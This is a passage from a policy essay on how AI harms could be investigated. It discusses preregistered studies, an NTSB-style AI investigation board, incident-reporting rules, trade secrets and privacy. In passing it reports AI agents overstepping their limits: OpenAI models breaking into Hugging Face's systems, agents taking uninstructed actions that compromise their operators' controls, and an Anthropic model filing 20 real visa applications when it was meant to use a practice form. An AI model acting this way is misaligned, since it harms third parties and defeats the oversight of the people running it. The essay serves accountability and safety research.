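Publishing the main measure and the planned analysis beforehand removes most of this freedom. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome publicly, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, including the treatments available, but worse treatments alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

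Opponents can also design a study together. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' daily happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising above that level. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They found that happiness levelled off at about $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth and kept rising for most others, so each had been partly right.

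A developer's epidemiologist and a claimant's could do the same for chatbots. They would agree beforehand on the definitions, the baseline and the result that would change each one's mind. Lawyers will be reluctant to let their experts sign such an agreement, because it is very hard for a side to reject the results of a study it helped design. Such a study is therefore more likely before a lawsuit than during one.

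### Proposals for an AI investigator

Calls for an AI investigation body grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Experts called for a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). Toh wanted the government to examine systemic failures with regulation in mind (*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

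*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sets out a more detailed plan. It recommends compulsory independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an action to a particular AI agent. They would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them, which is more than the NTSB can require. To encourage early and candid reports, the paper recommends piloting "safe harbour" arrangements, which limit the legal consequences of reporting.

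The American government has so far done more about reporting than about investigation. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices, which include keeping tamper-resistant logs and analysing root causes. The practices apply to "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An event doesn't count if an attacker's hidden instructions were the primary cause. A developer must therefore judge the cause before it knows whether an event is a control incident, and it may prefer to conclude that an attacker was responsible.

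In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a bill to create a standing review board. Congress has moved slowly on such ideas. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor.

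President Biden created an earlier board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, by executive order. It began work in 2022 with members from government and technology companies. Although it had no subpoena power, it published a report in 2024 that severely criticized Microsoft's security. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. The board would have been harder to stop if Congress had created it.

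GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can investigate self-driving vehicle incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. This is probably the closest existing law comes to an AI version of the NTSB, but it covers only vehicles.

The NTSB spends around $140 million a year, and its *FY2027 Budget Submission* says the vast majority goes on staff. At the same cost per head, an AI body with 100 staff would need about $35 million a year. It might need considerably more, because it would compete with AI companies for engineers. A compulsory levy on developers could pay for it, provided they could not withhold the money after a finding they disliked.

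### Objections

Developers will object that investigators could expose trade secrets. The NTSB already handles secrets from aircraft makers. It can publish them only to protect health and safety, and must normally let the company comment first. But its rules, which FindLaw reproduces, also let it share one party's confidential information with other parties. In an AI investigation, those parties might be direct competitors, so the rule for such investigations should be narrower. Investigators could also test a model on the developer's own computers without taking a copy.

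User privacy is a more serious problem, since a chat log can contain things that someone has told nobody else. The law on cockpit recordings is a useful precedent. It bars the NTSB from releasing the recording itself, but the agency publishes the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. An investigator of AI harms could likewise publish the relevant parts of an injured person's chats, with the consent of that person or the family, and publish only totals for other users.

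Hoefer notes that a report explaining what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a claimant or prosecutor as to another safety team, which can discourage candour. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because people report less when they expect punishment. The NTSB's compromise, which protects the investigators' conclusions but leaves the underlying facts available, is better than a broad safe harbour. If the protection also covered logs, a developer could keep damaging records from a claimant by handing them to the investigator.

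The party system also risks capture by industry. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that reviewed the system for the NTSB around 2000, warned that the prospect of lawsuits gave parties a conflict of interest and urged the board to use more outside experts. An AI investigation body would be at greater risk of capture because few people outside the developers know how the largest models work. It could reduce the risk by admitting university researchers as parties and barring its staff from joining a company they have recently investigated.

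Models also change much faster than cars. The Ford investigations took two years, by which time a chatbot developer might have replaced its model several times. Preserving the old model is not difficult, because its weights are a large file. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. An investigator would also need the other records required for a faithful replay. The investigator could publish early findings within weeks and run the recorded inputs on the current model to check whether the fault remains.

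### Matching the investigator to the harm

The NTSB model fits incidents in which AI agents act on outside systems. These incidents happen at a definite time and leave logs, and the disagreement is usually about machines and the people who configured them. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. An investigator with a subpoena could get the transcripts, rerun the task with a working practice page, and test whether blocking internet access would have prevented the filings.

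Investigating individual cases, however many, would not establish whether chatbots cause psychosis or loneliness across millions of users. That requires studies by a jointly funded institute that has access to logs and health records and publishes its analysis plan. A court-appointed panel becomes useful after those studies exist, because it can then answer the question of general causation once for all the lawsuits.

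Establishing the cause of a single death, or of the invented man's hospital admission, requires both kinds of evidence, and a court still has to make the final judgement. An investigator could reconstruct his ten weeks, and an institute could replace the invented risk ratio with a measured one, but neither could observe what he would have done without the chatbot. An investigator could not take every case, so it should publish its rules for choosing them. If it chose the deaths with the most press coverage, its findings would be as skewed as the incident databases.
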